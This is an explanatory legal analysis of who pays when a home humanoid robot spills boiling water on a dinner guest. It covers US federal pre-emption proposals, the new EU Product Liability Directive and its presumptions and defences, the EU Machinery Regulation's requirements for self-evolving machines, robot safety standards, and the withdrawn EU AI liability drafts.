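- The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In its place, large developers would face audits, safety reporting and penalties, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains.
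- Senate negotiators have discussed requiring developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks, while overriding state AI laws. They had published no text when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the talks.
- The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and override some state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would also let states give people greater protection.
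- The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would block some state claims over errors that arise when a professional uses AI to serve clients. It could matter if a robot injured someone in a clinic, but not at a dinner party.

How much the neighbour loses would depend on the wording of any override. A ban on laws "targeting" AI development would probably not affect her main claim, because ordinary product liability applies to ladders and kettles as well as robots. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, is more likely to be overridden because it applies only to AI. A broader override of state "AI laws" could lead to years of argument about whether a court's ruling on a robot's design counts as an AI law.

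## What does the new EU Product Liability Directive give an injured bystander?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. A directive sets out what each member state's own law must achieve, so the neighbour would sue under German or Polish law, for example, not under the directive itself. The new rules would make her case much easier to prove, but she would still lose if the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

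### Which robots, and who can claim

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products supplied on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Which rules apply depends on when a company first supplies the individual robot in the EU. A robot that a dealer has had in stock since November stays under the 1985 rules even if the owner buys it in January and it burns a bystander in 2029. The old rules therefore cover all the robots now in European homes and shops. Like the new rules, they let bystanders sue without proving carelessness, but they include no right to see the maker's evidence and no presumptions to help with proof. They also let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, which could defeat a claim over a bad software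 update.

An older robot might still come under the new rules if an update changes it enough. Under recital 40 of the directive, a product that an update substantially modifies counts as newly supplied on the day of the update. Recitals don't bind courts, but they guide how courts read the articles. If a robot sold for folding towels learned to carry boiling pots through a 2027 update, the neighbour could argue that it was a new product from then on.

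Any individual who suffers damage can claim, so the neighbour can claim even though she never bought or used the robot. The maker owes her for her treatment and lost earnings, but national law decides how much she gets for pain, if anything, so pain is the least certain part of her 300,000 euros. A health insurer that paid for her treatment can take over that part of the claim. The maker cannot limit its liability to her through its terms of sale, and member states cannot cap it. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the robot reached the market.

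If a Chinese company made the robot, an injured bystander could sue the company that imported it into the EU, or the maker's authorised representative there, instead of suing in China. If neither exists, she could sue the firm that stored and shipped the robot. A shop becomes liable if she asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace that gave buyers the impression it was the seller.

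### Voice control counts as part of the robot

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but Article 4 of the directive lists it as one, whether it runs inside the robot or on a distant server. The robot maker is therefore liable for a defective AI model in its robot, even a free one it downloaded (the section on sharing the bill covers the model's developer).

An online service also counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker controls it. The recitals include a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking as an example. If the maker's speech-recognition service transcribed "slowly" as "quickly" in the command "take that pot to the table, slowly", the neighbour could treat the error as a defect in the robot. Internet access does not count as a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection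 drops may be defective.

Remote operators are harder to classify because the directive does not cover services as such. An employee's work steering NEO through a headset is somewhere between a digital service and ordinary human work, and no court has had to decide which it is. The neighbour could still sue the operator's employer under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### How safe the robot has to be

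Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular neighbour or owner expected. The test resembles the American consumer expectations test, but courts apply it to complicated products as well as simple ones. It also protects bystanders better, because even if home robots spilled things so often that people came to expect it, they would still be entitled to expect better.

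The neighbour does not have to propose a safer design, although an expert's evidence about one would help her. A court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of them would matter here:

- **Presentation.** A video of the robot serving soup to guests raises the level of safety that the public can expect. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- **Foreseeable use.** This includes some misuse, such as lapses in concentration and the way children behave. An owner who says "quickly" is well within it.
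- **Learning after sale.** According to recital 32, a maker that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Timing.** If the maker still controls the robot, a court can judge it as it was on the evening of the burn, not as it was on the day of the sale. Being able to send updates counts as control.

Because of the last two points, the maker would be responsible for the behaviour whether the robot had learned to cut corners in the owner's kitchen or had picked up the habit from an overnight update, so the neighbour would not need to find out which.

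A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Many robots run the same software, so a bystander who won in Munich could make the next bystander's case much easier if courts accept that robots running the same version of a model are one series. However, a better product or a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. If the maker slowed its robots near people a week after the burn, the neighbour would still need other evidence of a defect.

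### Getting the robot's logs

The neighbour first has to prove the burn with her medical records. She then needs the evidence that the maker holds. Civil courts in much of Europe have limited powers to make a company hand over its files, but article 9 requires every member state to let its courts order disclosure in these cases.

To use this right, she has to present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. Her statement, the owner's account of the instruction, and photographs of the room should be enough. She could then ask for the robot's log and video from that evening, the version of the AI model, and the maker's tests with hot liquids and records of other spills.

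The court can order the maker to present all this in a form she can understand, which matters when the log consists of hundreds of joint targets a second. The maker may have to compile what it has into a new document, such as a timeline of the robot's speed and its distance from the chair.

Disclosure covers only what is necessary and proportionate, so it is narrower than American discovery. A judge would probably reject a request for every email about safety. The maker can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, and can also demand relevant evidence from the neighbour. The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if a separate developer trained the model, the neighbour may also have to sue that developer to get its test results.

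Countries are also implementing this right differently. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order the production of newly compiled documents, and that Finland's doesn't allow fines or bailiffs to be used to enforce an order. Finland's limit may matter less than it seems, because a maker that withholds relevant evidence faces a presumption that its robot was defective.

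### What the court presumes, and how the maker can answer

The neighbour starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 then contains five presumptions, and the maker has the right to rebut each of them:

| What the court presumes | When it applies | How the maker could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | Other evidence that the robot was safe |
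| Defect | The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm (see the next section) | Evidence that the robot was as safe as the rule intended |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | Video of a guest bumping the robot's arm |
| Causation | The robot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Evidence that a pot handle snapped |
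| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Logs and tests that explain the accident another way |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions would fit a robot whose arm jerked and threw the pot. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. It is less clear whether the presumption fits water slopping over the rim, because people also spill water when they hurry.

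The last presumption suits the test case best. Suppose the maker discloses everything and the log shows that the robot passed 40 centimetres behind the chair at full walking speed, but nobody can work out from the model's billions of numbers why the robot took that path. The recitals list machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as sources of excessive difficulty. The neighbour has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI causes it.

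She would also have to show that a defect is likely. The spill tests described in the section on American law would help, and she might not need to pay for them if the maker's own files contained similar results.

The directive does not define "likely", but it has to mean less than the usual standard of proof, which is high in many European countries. A German judge must normally be convinced of a fact beyond serious doubt. If the evidence made a defect about 60% likely, the neighbour would lose under that standard, whereas an American claimant would win because a defect was more likely than not. The presumption could therefore lower what a European claimant has to prove to roughly the American standard. It also requires the maker to disprove the defect. In Germany, the maker would normally have to prove that the product was not defective, and raising doubts would not be enough.

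Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the national laws, found that Finland and Sweden had drafted this presumption with a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are valid.

Causation should be easier for her to prove. If the court accepts that the robot was defective because it carried open pots too fast and too close to people, a scald is the typical result of that defect. The maker could still show that something else caused the burn, for instance with video of another guest standing up and hitting the robot's elbow. But the maker may still be liable if a robot with a reasonable safety margin would have avoided the collision.

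### Defences when the maker can still send updates

A maker can also escape liability for a defective robot by proving a defence in article 11, such as that the defect probably did not exist when the robot reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, an online service or a substantial modification within the maker's control. The maker of the neighbour's robot could not use this defence if its own update made the robot unsafe.

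The maker also loses that defence if the defect was the lack of an update needed to keep the robot safe. If the maker knew of ten similar spills and never reduced the robot's speed, the neighbour would be in a better position than in the United States, where no established rule requires the maker to send an update. The article refers simply to updates "necessary to maintain safety". The maker might reply that the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article's wording is broader.

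If the robot was safe when sold and became defective only because its owner refused to install an update, the recitals indicate that the maker should not be liable, since installation was beyond the maker's control. The owner's refusal does not excuse the maker if the robot was already defective when sold.

Another defence, the development risk defence, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Article 11(2) does not remove it. Courts ask what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not what the maker's engineers happened to know. A robot maker might argue that nobody can predict every movement of a neural network, but researchers have already published warnings that robots can make physically unsafe plans. If an expert can find 20 spills in 1,000 trips, the maker could have found them with the same test.

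The defence is more likely to succeed for a failure so rare or strange that no realistic testing would have revealed it. Even then, the maker probably can't rely on what was known at the time of sale if it could still update the robot, because the recitals refer to knowledge throughout the period the product was under the maker's control. A weakness that researchers discovered in 2028 could therefore defeat the defence for a robot sold in 2027 that burned someone in 2029.

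Countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and Finland plans to do so. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept the defence or plan to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular products.

### When the robot was safe enough

These presumptions help the neighbour when facts are missing, but they don't make the maker liable for every burn or settle how much safety the public is entitled to expect. If the log shows exactly what the robot did, the dispute may be entirely about whether that was safe enough.

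Suppose the robot put the lid on, slowed down, stayed a metre from the chair and announced that hot water was coming. A child then ran into its legs, and some water escaped under the lid. In the maker's tests, the robot spilled water once in 5,000 trips, compared with once in 1,000 when careful adults carry the same pot. (These numbers are invented.) The neighbour's burn is just as serious, but a court would probably find the robot not defective, so the maker would owe her nothing under the directive.

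The neighbour could object to comparing the robot with a person, arguing that the public is entitled to expect more of a machine that never gets tired or distracted, and that a robot could have waited until the child had gone. The maker would reply that no household product is perfectly safe. Courts have not yet settled whether to compare a robot with a careful person or with the best robot available, and the choice could decide many cases.

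If the bystander's claim against the maker fails, she can still sue the owner under national law. In France the owner would probably have to pay even without being careless, but in Germany a careful owner would not. She might then have to bear any loss her health insurance doesn't cover. In Europe, the losing side in a lawsuit also usually pays at least part of the other side's legal costs.

### Why it matters who gave the instruction

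Under Article 13, the maker's liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act, such as the owner's carelessness, together cause the damage. In Florida, if a jury put 67% of the blame on the owner, the robot maker would owe the neighbour only $99,000 of her $300,000. Under the directive, the maker of a defective robot would owe her the full 300,000 euros, however careless the owner was.

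The maker can still use the instruction to argue that the robot was not defective. A court might decide that the public can't expect a robot to safely handle a bizarre order. That argument is weak when the owner has only told the robot to hurry, or even to pass the pot over her head, because a maker can foresee such orders.

Now suppose the neighbour herself said, "take that pot to the table, quickly". She would no longer be a bystander, but she could still claim because the directive covers any injured person. The court could now reduce or refuse her compensation, though, if her own fault contributed to the burn.

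She has a good answer if she had never encountered the robot before, since a guest may reasonably assume a household robot will not scald her if she asks it to hurry. If the court still put her share of the blame at 20%, she would receive 240,000 euros. Her share would be larger if she had seen the robot spill soup earlier that evening, or had told it to pass the pot over her head. If she had ordered it to tip the pot into her lap to see whether it would obey, she might get nothing.

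A court can also consider the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible, so it might reduce the neighbour's award if her own seven-year-old shouted the order. The maker would still owe her full compensation if the owner's seven-year-old shouted it, because that child would be a third party.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most seem likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, and seven more, including France and Ireland, had started work but not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

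Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Januschewsky also found that by 4 December Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament. At least four countries are therefore ready, and the Netherlands and Slovakia, which had bills in parliament in late summer, may be too.

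A neighbour who lives in a country that hasn't yet passed a law implementing the directive can't rely on the directive itself because, as Freeman and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly. EU directives bind governments, and the EU's Court of Justice has long held that one private party cannot enforce a directive against another. She would have to sue under the existing national law, which implements the 1985 rules and stays in force until parliament replaces it.

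Judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the law's wording allows. A Spanish judge could probably treat the robot's software as part of a product, but would find it much harder to add a presumption the statute does not contain.

If the bystander lost her case because her country had not implemented the directive on time, she could sue the state. In *Francovich v Italy* (1991), the Court of Justice ruled that governments may have to compensate people for losses caused by such a delay. She would have to show that she would have won under the new rules, which would mean arguing most of her case against the robot maker again.

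In Great Britain, a bystander would still sue under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive and has none of the new presumptions. But Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time*, an update on national progress by the law firm CMS.

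## What does the EU Machinery Regulation demand, and how does a breach help a claim?

If the neighbour can show that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent burns like hers, a European court must presume that the robot was defective. The most detailed requirements that may qualify are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company may sell it in the EU, but it does not itself award compensation. National authorities enforce it by making manufacturers fix, withdraw or recall their machines, and each country sets its own penalties.

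The Machinery Regulation binds companies directly, so a country can't weaken it by being late with its own legislation. It replaces a 2006 directive, which still covers robots that reach the market before 20 January 2027. A robot first supplied at Christmas 2026 could therefore come under the new product liability rules and the old machine safety rules, which contain nothing specific to machine learning.

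### Does a home humanoid count as machinery?

The Regulation defines machinery as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". A circular saw is made for cutting, but the owner of a home humanoid can give it many different jobs. Its maker could argue that it has no specific application and so is not machinery.

That argument probably fails, because doing household jobs on command is an application, even if a broad one. The definition also covers an assembly that lacks only the software for its manufacturer's intended application, so a robot can be machinery even if its purpose comes from software. The main alternative is "partly completed machinery", which cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant only to be built into something else. A bare factory arm can fit that description, but a robot that can walk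 and fetch a pot as delivered does not.

The exclusion for household appliances is a more serious obstacle. Article 2(2)(p) excludes appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a robot with a wireless connection is radio equipment. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and lists vacuum cleaners as an example. A maker could argue that a humanoid that tidies rooms and folds towels is also a household appliance.

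The neighbour would reply that nobody calls a walking machine that can lift a pan of boiling water an appliance. Standards writers seem to agree with her. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists both the 2006 directive and the new Regulation as legislation related to the European standard for service robots, which covers robots for personal use. Her reading seems better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

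If she is wrong, she can still rely on the safety objectives for radio equipment. These include protection against non-electrical dangers that experience has revealed, but the maker of a new kind of robot could argue that there is no such experience yet. The problem does not arise for a robot sold for shops or care homes, because it is not intended for domestic use. Spectators at a trade fair get less protection, because a company may display a robot that breaks the rules if it posts a visible sign disclosing this. The company must still take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

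### What the maker has to build in

Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, mostly sets goals. It gives no maximum speed for a robot near people and no minimum distance from a chair. If current technology cannot reach a goal, the maker has to get as close to it as possible.

The maker must first assess the robot's risks, including those from misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", which clearly covers telling a robot to hurry. If the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve after the sale, the assessment must also include the hazards the maker can foresee from this. The maker must then remove each hazard if possible, add safeguards if not, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. If the maker could have made the robot go round the guest, writing "keep guests away" in the manual is not enough to comply.

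Errors in the control system's logic and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to hazardous situations. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its "defined task and movement space" and be correctable at any time. These limits suit a welding robot in a marked cell, but the maker of a home robot could define the task as housework and the space as the whole home. The requirement would then rule out very little.

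Where relevant, such a robot has to respond appropriately to people, for example by speaking or gesturing, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. The Regulation uses "operator" for anyone who installs, runs, cleans or moves a machine. That includes the owner but not the neighbour, who is an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone. The rule therefore more clearly supports telling the owner "I am taking the pot behind your guest" than telling the neighbour "Hot water behind you", although the second warning would help more. The neighbour could rely on a separate rule that requires warnings about any remaining risk.

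If a single control can start several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This requirement for buttons and levers could be very important for spoken instructions, because a microphone that accepts any sentence can start a great many actions. A court would first have to accept that the microphone is a control device.

Section 1.3.7 requires the maker of a machine that shares a space with people to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts and to take account of the psychological stress of being near the machine. A mobile robot that works autonomously must either stay inside a protected enclosure or detect people, pets and obstacles nearby, and only detection makes sense in a dining room.

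The emergency stop has to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Those aims conflict when a two-legged robot is holding an open pot of water, because cutting power to the motors can make it fall and an abrupt halt can spill the water. The Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, so the maker can't defend against the neighbour's claim by saying the owner could have pressed the button.

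Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that lets a person check on the machine from a distance, receive alerts, and stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not run while this function is inactive. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, so an owner with a phone app might satisfy the rule while doing something else. A 1X employee who steers NEO through a chore would count as a driver, because steering goes far beyond what a supervisor may do. A remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the signal disappears.

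Two further duties could produce evidence. Sales literature must not contradict the safety instructions, so a manufacturer breaks the rules if its video shows the robot serving soup but its manual forbids hot liquids. A manufacturer must also immediately correct, withdraw or recall its machines if it has reason to believe they don't comply, for example because ten similar spills suggest that the design doesn't meet Annex III.

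### Records that may disappear after a year

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. Neither duty clearly extends to the AI model that plans the task. The records might show why the robot did not slow down near the chair, but not why it took that route.

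Under the Regulation, this data serves "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. A maker might cite that word to avoid giving the neighbour the data. She could answer that the Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure of relevant evidence, whatever the company's reason for collecting it. Her answer seems right, but courts have not settled the point. She has three years to sue, but the decision records may be gone after one year, so her lawyer should write to the maker within weeks of the burn and ask it to preserve them.

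### Who checks the safety functions

Most manufacturers assess their own machines and then attach the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six riskier categories that need a check by a notified body, an outside testing organisation designated by a government. Two of the six concern safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

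For a system built into a machine, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) tell notified bodies to assess only that system, not the whole machine. If a neural network detects people and slows the robot down, a notified body may have to examine the network. The vision-language-action model that chose the path behind the neighbour's chair probably wouldn't need this examination, because its job is to do the chore, not to protect anyone. Figure's balancing model is harder to classify, because it controls the robot's movements and Figure says it also keeps them safe.

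Manufacturers also disagree with testing companies and lawyers over what "self-evolving" means, because the Regulation does not define it. Nearly all the AI models in today's machines learn during training and then stay fixed until the next update. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that these models are covered too, because their behaviour came from learning and they can be as unpredictable in new situations as a model that is still learning. Intertek sells AI safety assessments, so it would benefit if this reading prevailed.

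The wording suggests that not every trained model is self-evolving, because otherwise the phrase would add nothing to the words "machine learning" beside it. Annex III also refers to a "learning phase" and to hazards from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which fits a machine that changes after the sale. But Intertek has a point about the purpose of the rule, because freezing a network does not make it less dangerous if it overlooks a seated guest.

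The Commission's official guide has not settled the dispute and won't bind courts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a tracker by a firm that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission had published only four chapters by November 2026, on protection against tampering, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, and the chapter about autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

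A robot that does keep learning after deployment poses a different problem because, as the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out, safety standards assume a machine's behaviour is fixed before certification. Certifying such a robot means approving a process that can produce new behaviour, and there is no clear way to recertify the robot as it changes. The survey suggests that changes are easier to audit when they happen outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for example in separate add-on modules.

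The Regulation's definition of a substantial modification does not solve this, because it covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that call for new protective devices or better stability. A maker would argue that it planned its own overnight update. The Product Liability Directive uses product safety law's test for a substantial modification where one exists, so this narrow definition also applies to machinery under the Directive. That weakens the previous section's argument that an update teaching an old robot to carry boiling pots could bring it under the new liability rules.

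### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was also going to apply to machine makers. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where they do not. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

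The case for the change is that companies would have one set of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies workplace risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Both laws would have applied to it. Now a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Rules written for machinery could also be more concrete than rules that must cover recruitment software as well.

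Critics of the amending regulation can cite one of its own recitals, which says that the AI Act deals with risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and complements product safety laws "without duplicating them". That undermines the complaint about overlap. The new requirements only have to "reflect" the AI Act, and nobody yet knows how closely they will. EUROGIP accepts that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. If the Commission misses its deadline, no high-risk duties will take effect in place of the new requirements.

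The neighbour has lost little legal protection so far, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in products to August 2028, so they would not have applied to a robot sold in 2027 anyway. Until the new requirements apply, the existing Annex III applies on its own, and makers can use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI systems meet it. The meaning of "self-evolving" will still matter in 2028, because the new requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and a safety component is high-risk only if its product needs an outside check.

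### Robot standards are still catching up

Technical standards fill in the numbers and test methods that Annex III leaves out. They are voluntary, but some are "harmonised", meaning the Commission has listed them in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Publishing the first list of harmonised standards under the new Regulation was a priority in April 2026, according to the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from the construction equipment industry association CECE, reports that the Commission wanted to carry over most of the existing standards.

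No existing standard fits a home humanoid well. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), comes closest because it includes mobile servant robots, but it was published years before language models planned a robot's tasks. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, deals with physical contact between people and robots and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

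A third standard is being drafted for robots that must balance actively, as a two-legged humanoid does. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, or ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026 and applies only in industrial settings. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years. According to the German standards body DIN, the planned European version excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids. Boiling water could arguably count as one.

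This is a wider pattern. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lagged behind the technology and that researchers gave standards less attention than physical safety.

Because of these gaps, the maker can't easily claim that it followed a harmonised standard for carrying hot liquids past people, but the neighbour also has no agreed distance or speed to hold it to. Breaking a voluntary standard can only help to show how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and does not raise the presumption of defect.

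### From a broken rule to a presumption of defect

The presumption in the Product Liability Directive applies only if the breached safety rule was intended to protect against the risk that injured the claimant. An English court applied a similar limit in *Gorris v Scott* (1874). A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that a statute required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the owner of the sheep lost his claim because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading.

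The neighbour therefore has to choose her rule carefully:

| Requirement in the Machinery Regulation | Is it meant to prevent a scald? | Can she show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people from hot parts and materials, and from hot material being ejected | Yes | Probably, if water in the owner's pot counts as "material" |
| Nothing the robot holds may fall or be ejected | Arguably | Uncertain, because the pot stayed in its grip and only the water escaped |
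| Logic errors and foreseeable human errors must not create hazards | Yes, because it covers hazards of every kind | Only if passing close behind the chair was an error, or the owner's "quickly" was |
| Prevent dangerous contact with moving parts | No, it is about blows and crushing | No, because the robot never touched her |
| Record safety decisions | No, it helps authorities check the machine | Possibly, but it would not raise this presumption |
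| Have a notified body check self-evolving safety functions | Doubtful, because it is a procedure and not a safety feature | Only if the robot has such a function |

Section 1.5.5, on extreme temperatures, is her best choice. The maker would argue that it concerns heat from the machine and its own materials, not from a customer's pot. But the hot plastic in a moulding machine often belongs to the customer too, and it would be odd if the section didn't cover that. Its second sentence requires protection against "hot or very cold material being ejected", with no mention of the material's source. If a court decided that slopping over a rim is not ejection, she would rely on the first sentence, which covers any injury from contact with hot materials.

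She also has to prove the breach, and a burn alone does not prove that the maker failed to take the necessary steps. The best evidence is likely to be the maker's risk assessment, which it must keep in its technical file for at least ten years and which she can ask the court to make it disclose. If the maker advertised the robot for kitchens but the assessment omits hot liquids, the maker skipped a mandatory step for the hazard that injured her. If the assessment does list hot liquids but the maker's only response was a line in the manual, she can argue that it went straight to a warning when it could have changed the robot's speed or route.

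A breach is harder for her to prove if the maker assessed the risk, tested the robot with full pots and set a lower speed near people, but some water still escaped. The maker would argue it took the steps the state of the art allowed. She might then do better with one of the other presumptions.

If she proves a breach, the maker can still rebut the presumption by showing that the robot was as safe as the rule was meant to make it. Compliance doesn't fully protect the maker. The Regulation lets authorities act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, and a court can find such a machine defective. The maker has a full defence only if the law required the unsafe design, which will be rare because Annex III leaves the design to the maker.

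American law gives a breach of a safety rule even more weight. Under section 4 of the Restatement on products liability, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective, not just presumed defective, with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. But the United States appears to have no mandatory federal safety standard for home humanoids, so an American neighbour would have no such rule to cite.

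## What would the withdrawn EU AI liability rules have changed?

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the neighbour sue the owner, or a care home or shop that runs a robot, because none of them made or sold the robot. EU institutions drafted rules for those claims in 2020 and again in 2022, but neither draft became law.

### What Parliament asked for in 2020

The first draft is part of the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose a regulation. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it had no legal force because Parliament cannot normally start EU legislation itself.

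The draft regulation concerned operators, defined as people or businesses that have some control over a risk from an AI system and benefit from its use. Parliament compared them to car owners. The host who owns the robot would qualify, and so might a company that keeps supplying the robot with data and updates, unless product liability law already covered it.

Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable. Only force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, would have excused them, even if they proved that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have needed liability insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused financial loss. Injured people would have had 30 years to sue.

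The neighbour's €300,000 claim is below the €2 million cap, but everyone hurt in the same operation of the AI system would have shared that amount. If a robot injured five people who each lost €500,000, each would have received only €400,000. The draft also listed medical costs and lost earnings but not pain, so the neighbour might not have recovered the part of her claim for pain.

Parliament left open whether a home robot was high-risk. It wanted an annex listing every high-risk system, but left the annex blank for the Commission to fill. A system would belong there if it could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Parliament contrasted systems that endanger strangers in a public square with those used on people who have usually consented, such as surgical patients. A robot in a busy shop is closer to the first group. A dinner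 guest is harder to place, since she chose to visit but nobody asked her to accept the risk of a robot carrying boiling water behind her.

For AI systems not on the list, the draft kept liability based on fault but reversed the burden of proof. The owner would have had to show that they chose a suitable robot for the job, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. An owner who kept chatting at the table would have struggled to prove they had monitored the robot, although the draft expected less of consumers than of businesses. Owners could also have escaped liability if somebody activated the robot without their knowledge, provided they had taken all reasonable measures to prevent this. That would have given owners a good reason to restrict whose voice can control the robot.

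### What the Commission proposed instead

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was much more cautious. It would have left each country's fault rules in place and changed only how claimants could obtain evidence and prove causation. Most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation thought strict liability was disproportionate. The Commission also argued that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available. It planned to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for countries to implement the directive.

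The proposal covered claims against anyone at fault, including developers and users. It would have mattered most for claims against owners and operators, who are not liable under product liability law.

Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. An injured person could have asked for such an order before suing if the company had already refused a direct request. A court could also have ordered disclosure from a company outside the lawsuit once the claimant had tried to get the evidence from the defendant. The Product Liability Directive has no such rule. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

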